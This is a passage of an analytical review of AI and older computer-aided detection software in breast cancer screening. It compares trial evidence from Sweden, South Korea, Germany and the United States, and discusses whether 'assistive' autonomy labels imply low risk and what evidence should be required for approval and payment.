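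The radiologists benefited less than the other readers. Their average sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the software. The researchers also used a formula to combine each reader's unaided scores with the software's scores, which the reader did not see. This raised the radiologists' sensitivity to 32.7%. With four radiologists, the difference between 29.3% and 32.7% means little, but keeping the two opinions separate has the clear advantage that the software cannot influence the reader's search or judgement. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulated double reading, AI as an independent second reader raised sensitivity without lowering specificity. Keeping the opinions separate does not help with cancers that are hard for both the reader and the software to detect.

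Kunar and Watson tested whether warnings help. Their participants had no medical training and learned to look for a few cancers that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. A red box correctly marked 60% of the cancers. Another 20% had a box in the wrong place, and the last 20% had no box. In the first experiment, half of the participants read a mild warning that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer, and the other half read that the boxes were helpful. The warning made no difference.

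In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the boxes were often wrong and told them to ignore the boxes. These participants missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms, than those encouraged to use the boxes. Both improvements were modest, and the statistical evidence for each was weak. The warned participants still benefited from correct boxes, apparently because they could not ignore them completely.

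Half of the images in the second experiment contained cancer. When Kunar and Watson tested the strong warning again with cancer in 10% of the images, it still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. In real screening, only about 0.5% of women have cancer.

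## Does today's AI escape the precedent?

Newer AI has done better in screening than CAD did. In large studies from Sweden, Germany, South Korea and the United States, radiologists found roughly 14% to 29% more cancers with AI, and recalls rose little or not at all. But the strongest of these studies, a Swedish randomised trial, compared AI-supported reading with reading by two unaided radiologists. There is much less evidence on the role CAD had in the United States, where the software marked images for a radiologist reading alone.

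### What changed in the software

Engineers chose the properties that older CAD measured, whereas deep-learning software learns what to measure during training. A convolutional neural network passes small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image. Early filters respond to simple local patterns such as an edge or a bright dot, and later layers respond to combinations of those patterns. During training, the software repeatedly compares its output for each image with the known answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The older ImageChecker also used a neural network for calcium specks, but only as one step in a largely hand-designed process.

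*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara built its product. Vara trained and validated its neural networks on more than two million images, and radiologists outlined findings on over 200,000 of them. The labels came from biopsies as well as radiologists' reports, and later screens confirmed which mammograms were normal. The software scores each image, takes the woman's earlier mammograms into account if available, and combines the results into one score for the examination.

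Older CAD tended to miss the same cancers as its readers, whereas a network that learns from biopsies can in principle pick up signs that radiologists overlook. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The software flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, which occurred in women the screening programme had cleared. However, when the researchers installed it at 12 sites, its scores no longer fitted the threshold they had set, and they had to recalibrate it.

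Newer products also tend to make fewer false marks. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) used software from the company Lunit that showed marks only if a mammogram scored at least 10 out of 100, which 6.25% of examinations did. The ImageChecker at its intermediate setting marked about 65% of normal examinations.

Vara's product is even more selective. Its "safety net" alerts the radiologist only if they have judged a mammogram clear and the software has classified it as highly suspicious. The table compares how many prompts readers saw for each missed cancer that the prompts helped them find. PRAIM is the German study that tested Vara's software. The ImageChecker row assumes the best case, that readers act on every correct mark.

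| | Examinations with a prompt, per 1,000 | Missed cancers found, per 1,000 | Prompted examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker, intermediate setting | about 650 | at most 1 | at least 650 |
| Lunit's software in AI-STREAM | 63 | 0.7 | 90 |
| Vara's alerts in PRAIM | 9 | 0.8 | 11 |

A radiologist who finds a cancer at every eleventh alert, or even every ninetieth, has good reason to take the next one seriously.

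Some new products are less selective. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* found that one, cmAssist, made 3.9 false marks per mammogram, no better than older CAD. Even good software raises more false alarms than a radiologist does. In a study of more than 30,000 American examinations, an AI system working alone would have had almost twice the radiologists' recall rate, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*.

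### The Swedish trial

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published the final results in January:

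| | Two readers without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI mainly tested whether women in the AI group would have more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether a new method is worse by more than a set margin. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI passed narrowly. Because the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, it shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

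The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and specificity did not fall. In the Italian CAD experiment, by contrast, readers found more cancers only by recalling more women. But the sensitivity figure needs closer examination.

Together with the interval cancer rates, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which matches the 29% increase that the trial's researchers had reported earlier. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would, without AI, have surfaced at the next screen, or later, or never. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

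The published figures therefore understate AI's advantage if the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous, because the other group had just as many such cancers and nobody counted them as missed. If the extra cancers were harmless, the figures overstate the advantage.

The types of cancer in each group give some support to both views. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives interim results for the trial's first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 184 invasive cancers with AI and 165 without, and 60 cases of DCIS with AI and 38 without, so just over half of the extra cancers were DCIS. In the final results, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but each is small enough to be due to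 chance.

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44.3% in the interim results. This fits with another review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

Despite that 90%, for most women with cancer MASAI probably compared two readers using AI with two readers without it, rather than one reader with two. The software sent the most suspicious mammograms to two radiologists, and most of the cancers were presumably among them. Like CADET II, the trial had no group in which one person read alone without AI. It also cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sorting the mammograms.

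Swedish readers also recall far fewer women than American readers do. The recall rate in the interim results was 2.0% without AI and 2.2% with it, compared with about 10% in the United States. A radiologist who recalls one woman in ten may already be finding some of the cancers that the software helped Swedish readers find.

### One reader in South Korea

AI-STREAM comes closer to the American use of CAD because one radiologist reads each mammogram in South Korea's national programme. The study covered 24,543 women at six academic hospitals, where breast specialists with more than ten years' experience read the mammograms. The specialist first recorded a decision without AI. After the system locked that decision, the AI's marks and score appeared, and the specialist recorded a second decision.

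The researchers also had five general radiologists read the same mammograms in a simulation that did not affect the women's care. General radiologists do most of the country's screening.

| | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists without AI | 123 | 5.01 | 4.48% |
| Breast specialists with AI | 140 | 5.70 | 4.53% |
| General radiologists without AI | 95 | 3.87 | 6.31% |
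| General radiologists with AI | 120 | 4.89 | 6.89% |
| AI alone | 128 | 5.21 | 6.25% |

The specialists found 17 more cancers with AI, a gain of 13.8%, and 11 of the 17 were invasive. They recalled only 13 more women in total, so they must have cancelled some recalls of healthy women after seeing the AI's output, which CAD's label did not allow readers to do.

The design has the same weakness as Freer and Ulissey's in Texas, since the specialists knew during the first reading that a reading with AI would follow. The study also could not show whether AI led them to dismiss cancers. Only recalled women had further tests, so if a specialist decided to recall a woman with cancer and then changed their mind because the software had marked nothing, her cancer would probably not have been counted. Chang and colleagues expect to have data on such cancers after 2026, when they link their records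 to the national cancer registry.

The results for general radiologists give a rough idea of how often readers acted on correct marks. Without AI, they missed 45 of the 140 cancers. The software missed 12, so it must have marked at least 33 of those 45. With AI, the general radiologists found 25 more cancers, so they acted on between 56% and 76% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed. The comparable figures for older CAD were 29% in Robert Nishikawa's experiment and at most 8% in Elodia Cole's.

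This estimate is probably too high, because the 140 cancers do not include any that the software marked but the specialists dismissed. Even so, the difference from CAD is large. With AI, the general radiologists made about six extra recalls for each extra cancer they found, compared with 16 recalls per cancer when they read alone. They still found fewer cancers and recalled more women than the software would have by itself, although only the difference in recalls was statistically significant.

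### Germany, where readers chose when to use AI

PRAIM is the largest of these studies, with 461,818 women in the analysis. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites could read each mammogram either in Vara's AI software or in their usual viewer. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of them had used the AI.

Before choosing a viewer, radiologists could see which mammograms the software had tagged as normal. Some used Vara's software for those and their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the usual viewer could enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the women in the control group were more likely to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether the software had tagged it as normal.

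| | Control group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8% more |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 5.7 | 6.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 38.4 | 44.5 | 16% more |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 38.3 | 37.4 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers detected and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It is reasonable, and the results barely changed when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. But the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on this adjustment, which a randomised trial would not have needed.

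DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in detection of invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Lehman's study of CAD on digital mammograms also found more DCIS and no clear change in invasive cancers.

The safety net is the part of PRAIM most like CAD, since it prompts a reader who has already formed an opinion. Radiologists using CAD had only an instruction on the label to read first, whereas Vara's software withholds the alert until they have judged the mammogram clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Of these cancers, 142 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204, but the second reader might have caught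 some.

PRAIM also gives some evidence of what happens when the software wrongly tags a cancer as normal. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group, or 0.13 per 1,000 mammograms with AI and 0.23 without. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it, compared with the 204 they found after alerts. The tag may not have caused it, since the two groups contained different women and radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags in the AI group. The comparison is crude, but in this programme the possible loss looks small beside the gain.

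Other results from routine screening also favour AI, though they have the usual problems of comparing different groups of women. Denmark's programme, which uses double reading, detected 7.0 cancers per 1,000 before it introduced AI and 8.2 afterwards, while recalls fell by about 20%. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports a rise from 5.8 to about 9.0 cancers per 1,000, with a recall rate 0.7 percentage points higher. Software alone is unlikely to explain an increase of more than half, so the two groups of women probably differed in other ways.

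### American clinics

The largest American study is ASSURE, which Louis, Wakelin and colleagues reported in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (2026). They compared screening before and after 109 sites in four states introduced AI from the company DeepHealth. All 579,583 examinations used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image from many X-ray views.

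The radiologists saw the software's marks and a rating of how suspicious the examination was. If the rating was above a set threshold and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the mammogram. If the specialist agreed with the software, they discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision. About 8% of all examinations had this extra review.

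A second study, published in *Radiology* on 21 July 2026, evaluated the same kind of system separately for 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists to* that general radiologists using AI found about as many cancers as specialists did, but that AI did not significantly change the specialists' detection rate.

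| | Cancers per 1,000, before / after | Recall rate, before / after | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis and colleagues, all radiologists | 4.59 / 5.58 | 10.6% / 11.1% | 6 |
| July 2026 study, general radiologists | 3.76 / 4.99 | 9.06% / 10.4% | 11 |

American radiologists ordinarily recall more than 20 women for each cancer they find, so the extra recalls in both studies found cancer unusually often. The radiologists in ASSURE had the ImageChecker both before and after the change, so the newer system added something that older CAD had not provided.

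But neither study isolates the effect of the marks. In the AI period, a specialist also checked general radiologists' mammograms that were most likely to contain a missed cancer, and that check could have produced much of the gain. Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate its effect from that of the marks. The best evidence on DeepHealth's marks without the extra review is an earlier reader study that they cite, in which sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6% and specificity hardly changed, but older CAD also had favourable reader studies.

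The timing probably inflates ASSURE's results as well. Its AI period ended in December 2022, seven months after the software was introduced, so most women were having their first screen with AI. According to the arithmetic Nishikawa used to defend CAD, some or all of a first-round rise in detection disappears in later rounds, even if the software keeps finding cancers earlier. ASSURE had no data on interval cancers or stage, which would show whether the benefit lasted.

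Seven of ASSURE's nine authors were employees or shareholders of DeepHealth, the other two were consultants to it, and a DeepHealth scientist led the July 2026 study. The two studies also had almost the same number of radiologists (96 and 95) and may overlap, so the second is not clearly independent confirmation of the first.

### Has better software answered the old objection?

The main objection to CAD was that readers had to reject thousands of false marks to benefit from one good one. The newer software is plainly better on this point, because it prompts readers far less often and they act on its correct prompts more often. It has also been tested in a large randomised trial in which detection rose and specificity held steady, and CAD never had such a result. Fenton's studies found no benefit from the ImageChecker, but that was a much weaker product, so their findings are not enough reason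 to dismiss today's AI.

Yet the evidence for the American use looks much like the evidence for CAD in 2001. AI-STREAM's gain of 13.8% comes from the same kind of comparison as Freer and Ulissey's 19.5%. CAD's gain mostly disappeared when researchers compared separate groups of mammograms read with and without it. The DeepHealth studies are the closest to such a comparison for AI with a single reader, but they combine the AI's marks with a second person's review. The laboratory experiments in the previous section also show that readers miss more cancers when newer AI fails to mark them.

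Much of the recent research has shifted to other uses of AI, such as sorting mammograms or leaving some unread. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a 2026 study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations, and both cancer detection and recalls rose by about 15%. Good results from such a system do not show that the software's marks help a radiologist who reads every examination.

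Software this much better very likely helps an American radiologist reading alone at least a little. The benefit is probably larger for general radiologists than for breast specialists, as both the Korean simulation and the July 2026 study suggest. The size of the benefit is uncertain, as is the share of it that comes from detecting harmless DCIS.

### The American trial

A randomised trial called PRISM (Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography) is now testing AI as an aid to the radiologist, the use that matters most in the United States. The researchers randomly assign each mammogram to be read by a radiologist alone or with Transpara, AI software from ScreenPoint Medical. A radiologist makes the final decision in both groups. The researchers plan to include about 400,000 mammograms, most of them tomosynthesis, from six medical centres in five states.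 UC Davis Health, which is analysing the data, calls PRISM the country's first large-scale randomised trial of AI for interpreting screening mammograms.

CAD's history is one reason for the PRISM trial. Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, points out that CAD's promise in experiments did not carry over to practice. "So this time, we want to do a better job," she says in UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The money comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, rather than from a manufacturer.

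PRISM avoids several problems that made the CAD studies hard to interpret. The same clinics contribute to both groups over the same period, and radiologists cannot choose when to use AI. Nishikawa's objection to counting cancers also largely does not apply, because the trial randomises mammograms rather than clinics. Cancers left over from earlier screens should therefore be equally common in both groups and should not hide a lasting difference.

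When radiologists in PRISM's AI group open an examination, they first see a one-page report from the software showing the overall risk, according to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry. PRISM will therefore measure the combined effect of useful prompts and any false reassurance, but it cannot show whether it would have been better for radiologists to read the mammogram before seeing the report.

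PRISM's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. If radiologists find five cancers per 1,000 without AI, each group will have about 1,000 detected cancers, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 9%. PRISM would therefore probably detect a gain as large as AI-STREAM's 14%, but would usually miss one of 5%. It should measure the recall rate much more precisely, to within about 0.2 percentage points.

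A difference in interval cancers, a secondary outcome, will be harder to detect. At the rate in Lehman's study, each group would have only about 140 within a year, so chance could produce a difference of more than 20%.

PRISM began in October 2025 and is still recruiting. The registry entry gives March 2028 as the date for completing the main measurements and March 2030 for the end of the study.

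## Is "assistive" a safe bottom rung on an autonomy scale?

In the PRISM trial, as with CAD, a radiologist makes the final decision about every woman. Autonomy scales, which rank systems by how much of a task they take over from a person, put this arrangement at or near the bottom, and some call it low risk. CAD's history only partly supports the low-risk label. Radiologists kept the great majority of CAD's false marks from leading to recalls, but giving them the final decision did not make the software useful or stop recalls from rising in film clinics.

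### Two scales and their lowest rungs

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The classification is in *Appendix S* of CPT, the AMA's set of billing codes, and took effect in January 2022. In the original wording, software is assistive when it "detects clinically relevant data without analysis or generated conclusions". A physician has to interpret the data and write the report.

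Mammography CAD was one of the original examples of assistive software. In *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain the thinking of the group that wrote the classification, and their table lists the mammography codes that include CAD as assistive. They write that assistive software draws the physician's attention to something that "might otherwise be missed", and that it does not reduce the physician's work. CAD's makers had described their products in much the same way. The example in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) is an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart problems from an electrocardiogram, but the definition had not changed, so CAD still fitted it.

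In May 2026 the AMA's panel accepted new definitions, which now appear in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*:

| Class | What the software produces | What the AMA writes about evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score, classification or interpretation | The output improves physicians' performance |
| Augmentative | A score, index or classification | Developers should validate it against a measure already in use or, if it is new, for its effect on patient management |
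| Autonomous | An independent interpretation | Recommendations should have clinical utility and demonstrated validity |

CAD marks alone would probably still count as assistive. Hologic's optional score from 0 to 100 looks like a reason to call the same product augmentative, so a clinic could move it up a class by changing a display setting. But the boundary is blurry, because the AMA also allows assistive output to include terms such as "likelihood of" and "risk for".

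The AMA does not call assistive software low risk. Its classes are meant to describe services for billing, and they depend mainly on the type of output. At the first of its three autonomous levels, a physician still has to accept or reject each recommendation. But the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* also presents the classes as a way to help physicians judge how much oversight an algorithm needs and to help insurers set payment policy. The CPT code set had one AI code when the classification was introduced in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43.

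The new statement that assistive output improves performance is a problem whether it is a requirement or a description. If software must improve performance to belong to the class, CAD would have trouble qualifying, since Lehman's group found no gain in accuracy. If the statement describes what assistive software does, CAD is a large counterexample. The AMA explicitly asks for validation only in the two higher classes. But a company seeking a permanent billing code must still supply published evidence of safety and effectiveness, so the wider process may still cover what the assistive definition omits.

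Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed the second scale in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2020, with five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. The lowest is "data presentation", according to Verdicchio and Perin's *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022). Bitterman's group wrote that the usual division into assistive and autonomous software "broadly captures the risk imparted by autonomous AI function". They argued that a clinician using an assistive algorithm makes the final judgement "and so should be held liable". At level 3, where the clinician is a backup, they thought liability should depend on whether the software or the clinician caused the error.

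Bitterman's group asked for more evidence at the lowest level than the AMA does. They argued that tests on stored data cannot fully establish clinical value even at level 1, and that every system, including assistive software, needs at least a closely supervised pilot in a clinic. They also warned that automation might reduce clinicians' attention.

Other writers have used the distinction less carefully. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* adopts it and lists CAD for breast cancer as an assistive tool. It cites Fenton's 2007 study there to show that CAD has been in use since the 1990s, but doesn't mention that the study found more recalls and lower accuracy with CAD.

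The clearest claim that the lowest rung is safe comes from dentistry. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, Shujaat (2026) rates software that annotates X-ray images as "very low" risk, one step above having no AI at all, because "clinicians remain cognitively engaged throughout the process". The framework lists automation bias as a risk only at the next level, where software makes recommendations. Shujaat presents the ratings as illustrative and acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* puts CAD at "Level 0.1" on a scale for radiology, because the final report is still entirely the radiologist's.

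### Why the lowest rung looks safe

Assistive software cannot do anything to a patient by itself. A false mark on a mammogram wastes only a few seconds unless a radiologist acts on it, whereas a false alarm from an unsupervised program leads to a recall. The radiologist also has information the software lacks, such as the woman's symptoms and, with older products, her earlier mammograms.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when software is assistive. A reader can reject one mark without rejecting the product, and a clinic can change the threshold or switch the software off without finding more people to read the mammograms. Switching it off gets harder once the software has replaced some readers. Bitterman's group feared that clinicians would lose skills they no longer practised, and suggested training them with simulated system failures. The group also wanted developers to test opaque algorithms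 as assistive tools before considering autonomous use.

The third argument concerns responsibility. Verdicchio and Perin argue that a responsible agent must be able to make decisions and be aware of that ability. Software lacks this awareness, so punishing it would mean nothing to it or to anyone else. They conclude that people should keep "meaningful human control" over AI in medicine and answer for what it does. An assistive product fits this principle easily, because a named doctor makes the decision.

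These are good reasons to begin with an assistive role, but that role may not be low risk in practice. CAD is an unusually large test of whether it is.

### Small shifts in millions of decisions

We can't tell how much software influences a decision just from knowing that a radiologist makes it. At the seven clinics in Fenton's 2007 study, radiologists still made every decision after CAD arrived, and the overall figures show no sign of change for about 97 women in 100. The rise in recalls averaged about 25 for each of the 38 radiologists, or one or two a month, which a radiologist would have had little chance of noticing.

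The same change is large across a whole screening programme. The table applies the results of three studies to a million mammograms, and then to the roughly 4.3 million screening mammograms that Medicare enrollees had with CAD in 2008. The 4.3 million figure is based on the claims that Rao and colleagues counted.

| Study | Recall rate without / with CAD | Extra recalls per million | Extra recalls among 4.3 million |
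|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, 2007 | 10.1% / 13.2% | 31,000 | 133,000 |
| Fenton, 2011 | 8.4% / 8.9% | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| Lehman, 2015 | 9.1% / 8.7% | none | none |

The 2007 results also imply about 2,900 more biopsies per million mammograms. For film clinics in general, the recall rate more likely rose by half to one percentage point, which would mean 5,000 to 10,000 extra recalls per million. The table treats the small fall that Lehman and colleagues found as no change. The Medicare column is only an illustration, because clinics were still changing from film to digital in 2008 and older women have different recall rates.

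All three rows describe software with the same formal role, so a scale based on that role would put them at the same level, even though the estimates range from no extra recalls to 31,000 per million. The number of women exposed matters as much as how far the software shifts decisions. If an autonomous program wrongly recalled an extra 10% of the women at one clinic with 10,000 screens a year, it would cause 1,000 needless recalls there. CAD could cause more than that by changing one decision in 200, because most of the country used it.

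### Does an engaged reader remove the risk?

Shujaat's low rating depends on clinicians staying mentally engaged. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes two ways that can fail. A reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, and an error of omission by failing to recall a woman with cancer because the software did not mark it.

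Neither error requires the software to recommend anything, so a scale that introduces automation bias only at the advisory level introduces it too late. In Stephen Taplin's study, radiologists found fewer of the cancers that plain CAD had left unmarked when they read with it than when they read without it. The software gave them exactly the perceptual help that Shujaat assigns to level 1.

Errors of omission also weaken the argument that a clinician can correct the software, because the reader has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some of these changes in behaviour are unavoidable, and thought designers might do better to allow for them than to demand more discipline from readers.

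### Clear responsibility is not the same as low risk

Naming the radiologist as the responsible person settles whom a patient can sue, but it may also make the software more influential. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability for medical AI, points out that a manufacturer faces less liability when a human user is always in control. It also suggests that following the machine's recommendation can look like the legally safer choice for a doctor. If so, making the doctor responsible also gives the doctor a reason to defer to the software. Fear of being sued probably wasn't the main cause of CAD's extra recalls, but the incentive still counts against the idea that clear liability makes a product safe.

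No rule about individual liability can also solve the problem of harm spread across many defensible decisions. Suppose CAD leads a radiologist to recall 25 more healthy women over 18 months. Each recall may be defensible because the marked spot did look slightly odd, so neither a court nor a colleague would recognise any single decision as a mistake. The harm appears only when someone compares recall rates, and nobody is clearly responsible for the increase, even though the radiologist is responsible for each recall.

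### More autonomy, sometimes with better evidence

A product that takes over more of the work may have better evidence behind it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software determined whether one or two readers would examine each mammogram, a larger role than CAD ever had. That randomised trial supports the software's use, whereas CAD spread through American screening without such a trial. The larger role isn't inherently safer, but a buyer who chose the lowest rung to avoid risk could end up with the less proven product.

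Some designs are hard to rank. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a proposal by Leibig and colleagues in which software alone reports the examinations it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest without seeing the software's predictions, and the software warns them only if they miss a lesion it detected with high confidence.

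This system has far more autonomy than CAD, but it interferes less with radiologists' judgement on the mammograms they do read, because they search without being distracted by marks or reassured by their absence. However, if the software wrongly calls a woman's mammogram normal, no radiologist reads it and could find her cancer. Which arrangement misses more cancers depends on how often the software makes that mistake and how much marks would have distracted the readers, and an autonomy level doesn't specify either. *The case for delegated AI autonomy* itself criticises the proposal for relying on the software's confidence without enough attention to the clinical context.

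### Three replies in defence of the scale

A defender of autonomy scales could answer that they rank systems by the worst error each can make, and were never meant to predict whether a system helps. This is right when comparing the same software at different levels of autonomy. If an unsupervised program overlooks a cancer, the woman goes home undiagnosed, while a radiologist using the program may still find it. In Taib's eye-tracking experiment, the typical reader still found some of the cancers that the AI had missed, though fewer than without AI. People aren't necessarily better backups at higher levels of autonomy, either. Alberdi and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial control, which found that automation left operators with fewer but more critical tasks, and with less practice at them.

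But if a reader always followed the software, there would be no difference between the rungs. The human decision makes the worst error less likely but no less serious. If a scale ranks products only by their worst errors, a low position on it doesn't show that a product works or needs little testing.

CAD's defenders could also argue, with good reason, that most of its known harm consisted of recalls and biopsies, and that the same software working alone would have caused far more. Recalling every woman whose examination the ImageChecker marked would have meant roughly 650,000 recalls per million women at its intermediate setting, and more than 500,000 even at the setting with the fewest marks. Radiologists using CAD in Fenton's 2007 study recalled 132,000 per million, and most of those women would have been recalled without it. Needless recalls are also less serious than missed cancers,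 as Alberdi's team accepts, and the evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers in ordinary practice is weak.

The comparison is a little unfair to unsupervised software, though. CAD's makers accepted so many false marks only because a radiologist would discard them, and nobody would have used that threshold for a program working alone. Human supervision prevented an enormous number of false alarms from the ImageChecker, but in the South Korean simulation, general radiologists using newer AI recalled more women than the AI would have recalled by itself. How much protection a radiologist provides depends on the radiologist and the software, so the autonomy level alone doesn't determine it.

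The third reply is that CAD's failure was a failure of the rules on evidence and payment, and the dates support it. CAD won approval and Medicare payment about two decades before either scale existed, so neither scale can have caused its spread. Fenton drew a similar practical lesson from Lehman's results in a commentary, which The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. The remedy in that headline concerns payment and would not change how software is classified.

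This reply is historically accurate. But regulators accepted CAD partly because they expected radiologists to discard false marks and lose nothing when marks were missing, and Shujaat's "very low" rating relies on a similar expectation. Stricter rules would have tested that expectation, while a low rating written into a scale could become a reason not to test it.

### What a scale would need to record

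Describing the division of labour in more detail would help a little. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots and AI in medicine, recommends describing a system on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who holds authority. This is better than a single label because a product can detect, sort and recommend to different degrees. Shujaat likewise classifies each function of a device separately. But the four dimensions cover only capabilities and authority, not how the system affects people's decisions.

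For that, someone has to study the person and the software together. Alberdi and colleagues treat the reader and CAD as a single system, and cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods showing that the best settings for a computer working alone are not always the best for a computer and person together. Pesapane, the Milan radiologist, makes the same demand of today's AI, writing that "the unit of evaluation must be the clinician-model pair". The mammography studies suggest what to record:

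| What to record | Example from mammography |
|---|---|
| How often readers change a decision after seeing the output, and in which direction | The German PRAIM study counted how often an alert changed a radiologist's assessment |
| Results with and without the software | Lehman's comparison of sensitivity with and without CAD |
| Readers' results when the software is wrong | Taplin's separate results for cancers that the software had left unmarked |
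| What readers see, and when | Marks alone or marks with a score, before or after a first reading |
| How many patients are exposed | About 4.3 million Medicare screening mammograms with CAD in 2008 |
| How soon anyone would notice an error | Further tests reveal a false recall, but a missed cancer may stay hidden until the next screen or later |

The first row is the most direct measure of influence, and software can collect it easily if readers record a decision before they see the output. It has to count changes in both directions, because a reader who adds ten recalls and cancels ten others has changed the care of 20 women without changing the recall rate. It misses any influence before the first decision, such as a reader searching less carefully because they expect help, so it can't replace a comparison with readers who have no software.

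None of these entries would stay fixed for long. A manufacturer can assign a product a level once and print that level on the label, but the product's effect depends on the clinic, the readers and the years of use, as the differences between the film and digital studies suggest.

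## What evidence should assistive software need before approval and payment?

The FDA approved CAD in 1998, Medicare began paying for it in 2001, and the first large study to measure its effect on sensitivity appeared in 2007. CAD's critics want good evidence earlier, and they want it to affect payment. American rules now meet part of this demand. A company selling detection software must show that the software improves readers' performance, usually in a test on stored images. The company does not ordinarily have to show that patients benefit, before or after the software goes on sale.

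### What the critics asked for

In a 2015 commentary on Lehman's study, Joshua Fenton called on Congress to end the Medicare benefit for CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* quotes his more general argument that "broad societal investment" in a new technology should wait until large evaluations show that it works in practice and justifies its cost. According to Pillar, writing for HealthManagement.org, Fenton conceded that improvements in digital mammography might have "swamped" a benefit that CAD once had. But a benefit lost to better images would not strengthen the case for paying for CAD.

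Joann Elmore, who led the malpractice survey described earlier, and Christoph Lee of the University of Washington published four lessons from CAD in *JAMA Health Forum* in February 2022. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarises them. Elmore and Lee recommend that researchers study how the form and timing of software's output affect physicians, ideally in routine clinical work, and that payment depend on better patient outcomes. They also say the FDA should keep evaluating products after clearing them, and national legislation should settle who is responsible when a physician using AI misses a cancer.

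Elmore and Lee wanted AI to find more invasive cancers with a poor prognosis and to reduce interval cancers. A test based on the total number of cancers found would be easier to pass, because a product could succeed by finding more DCIS.

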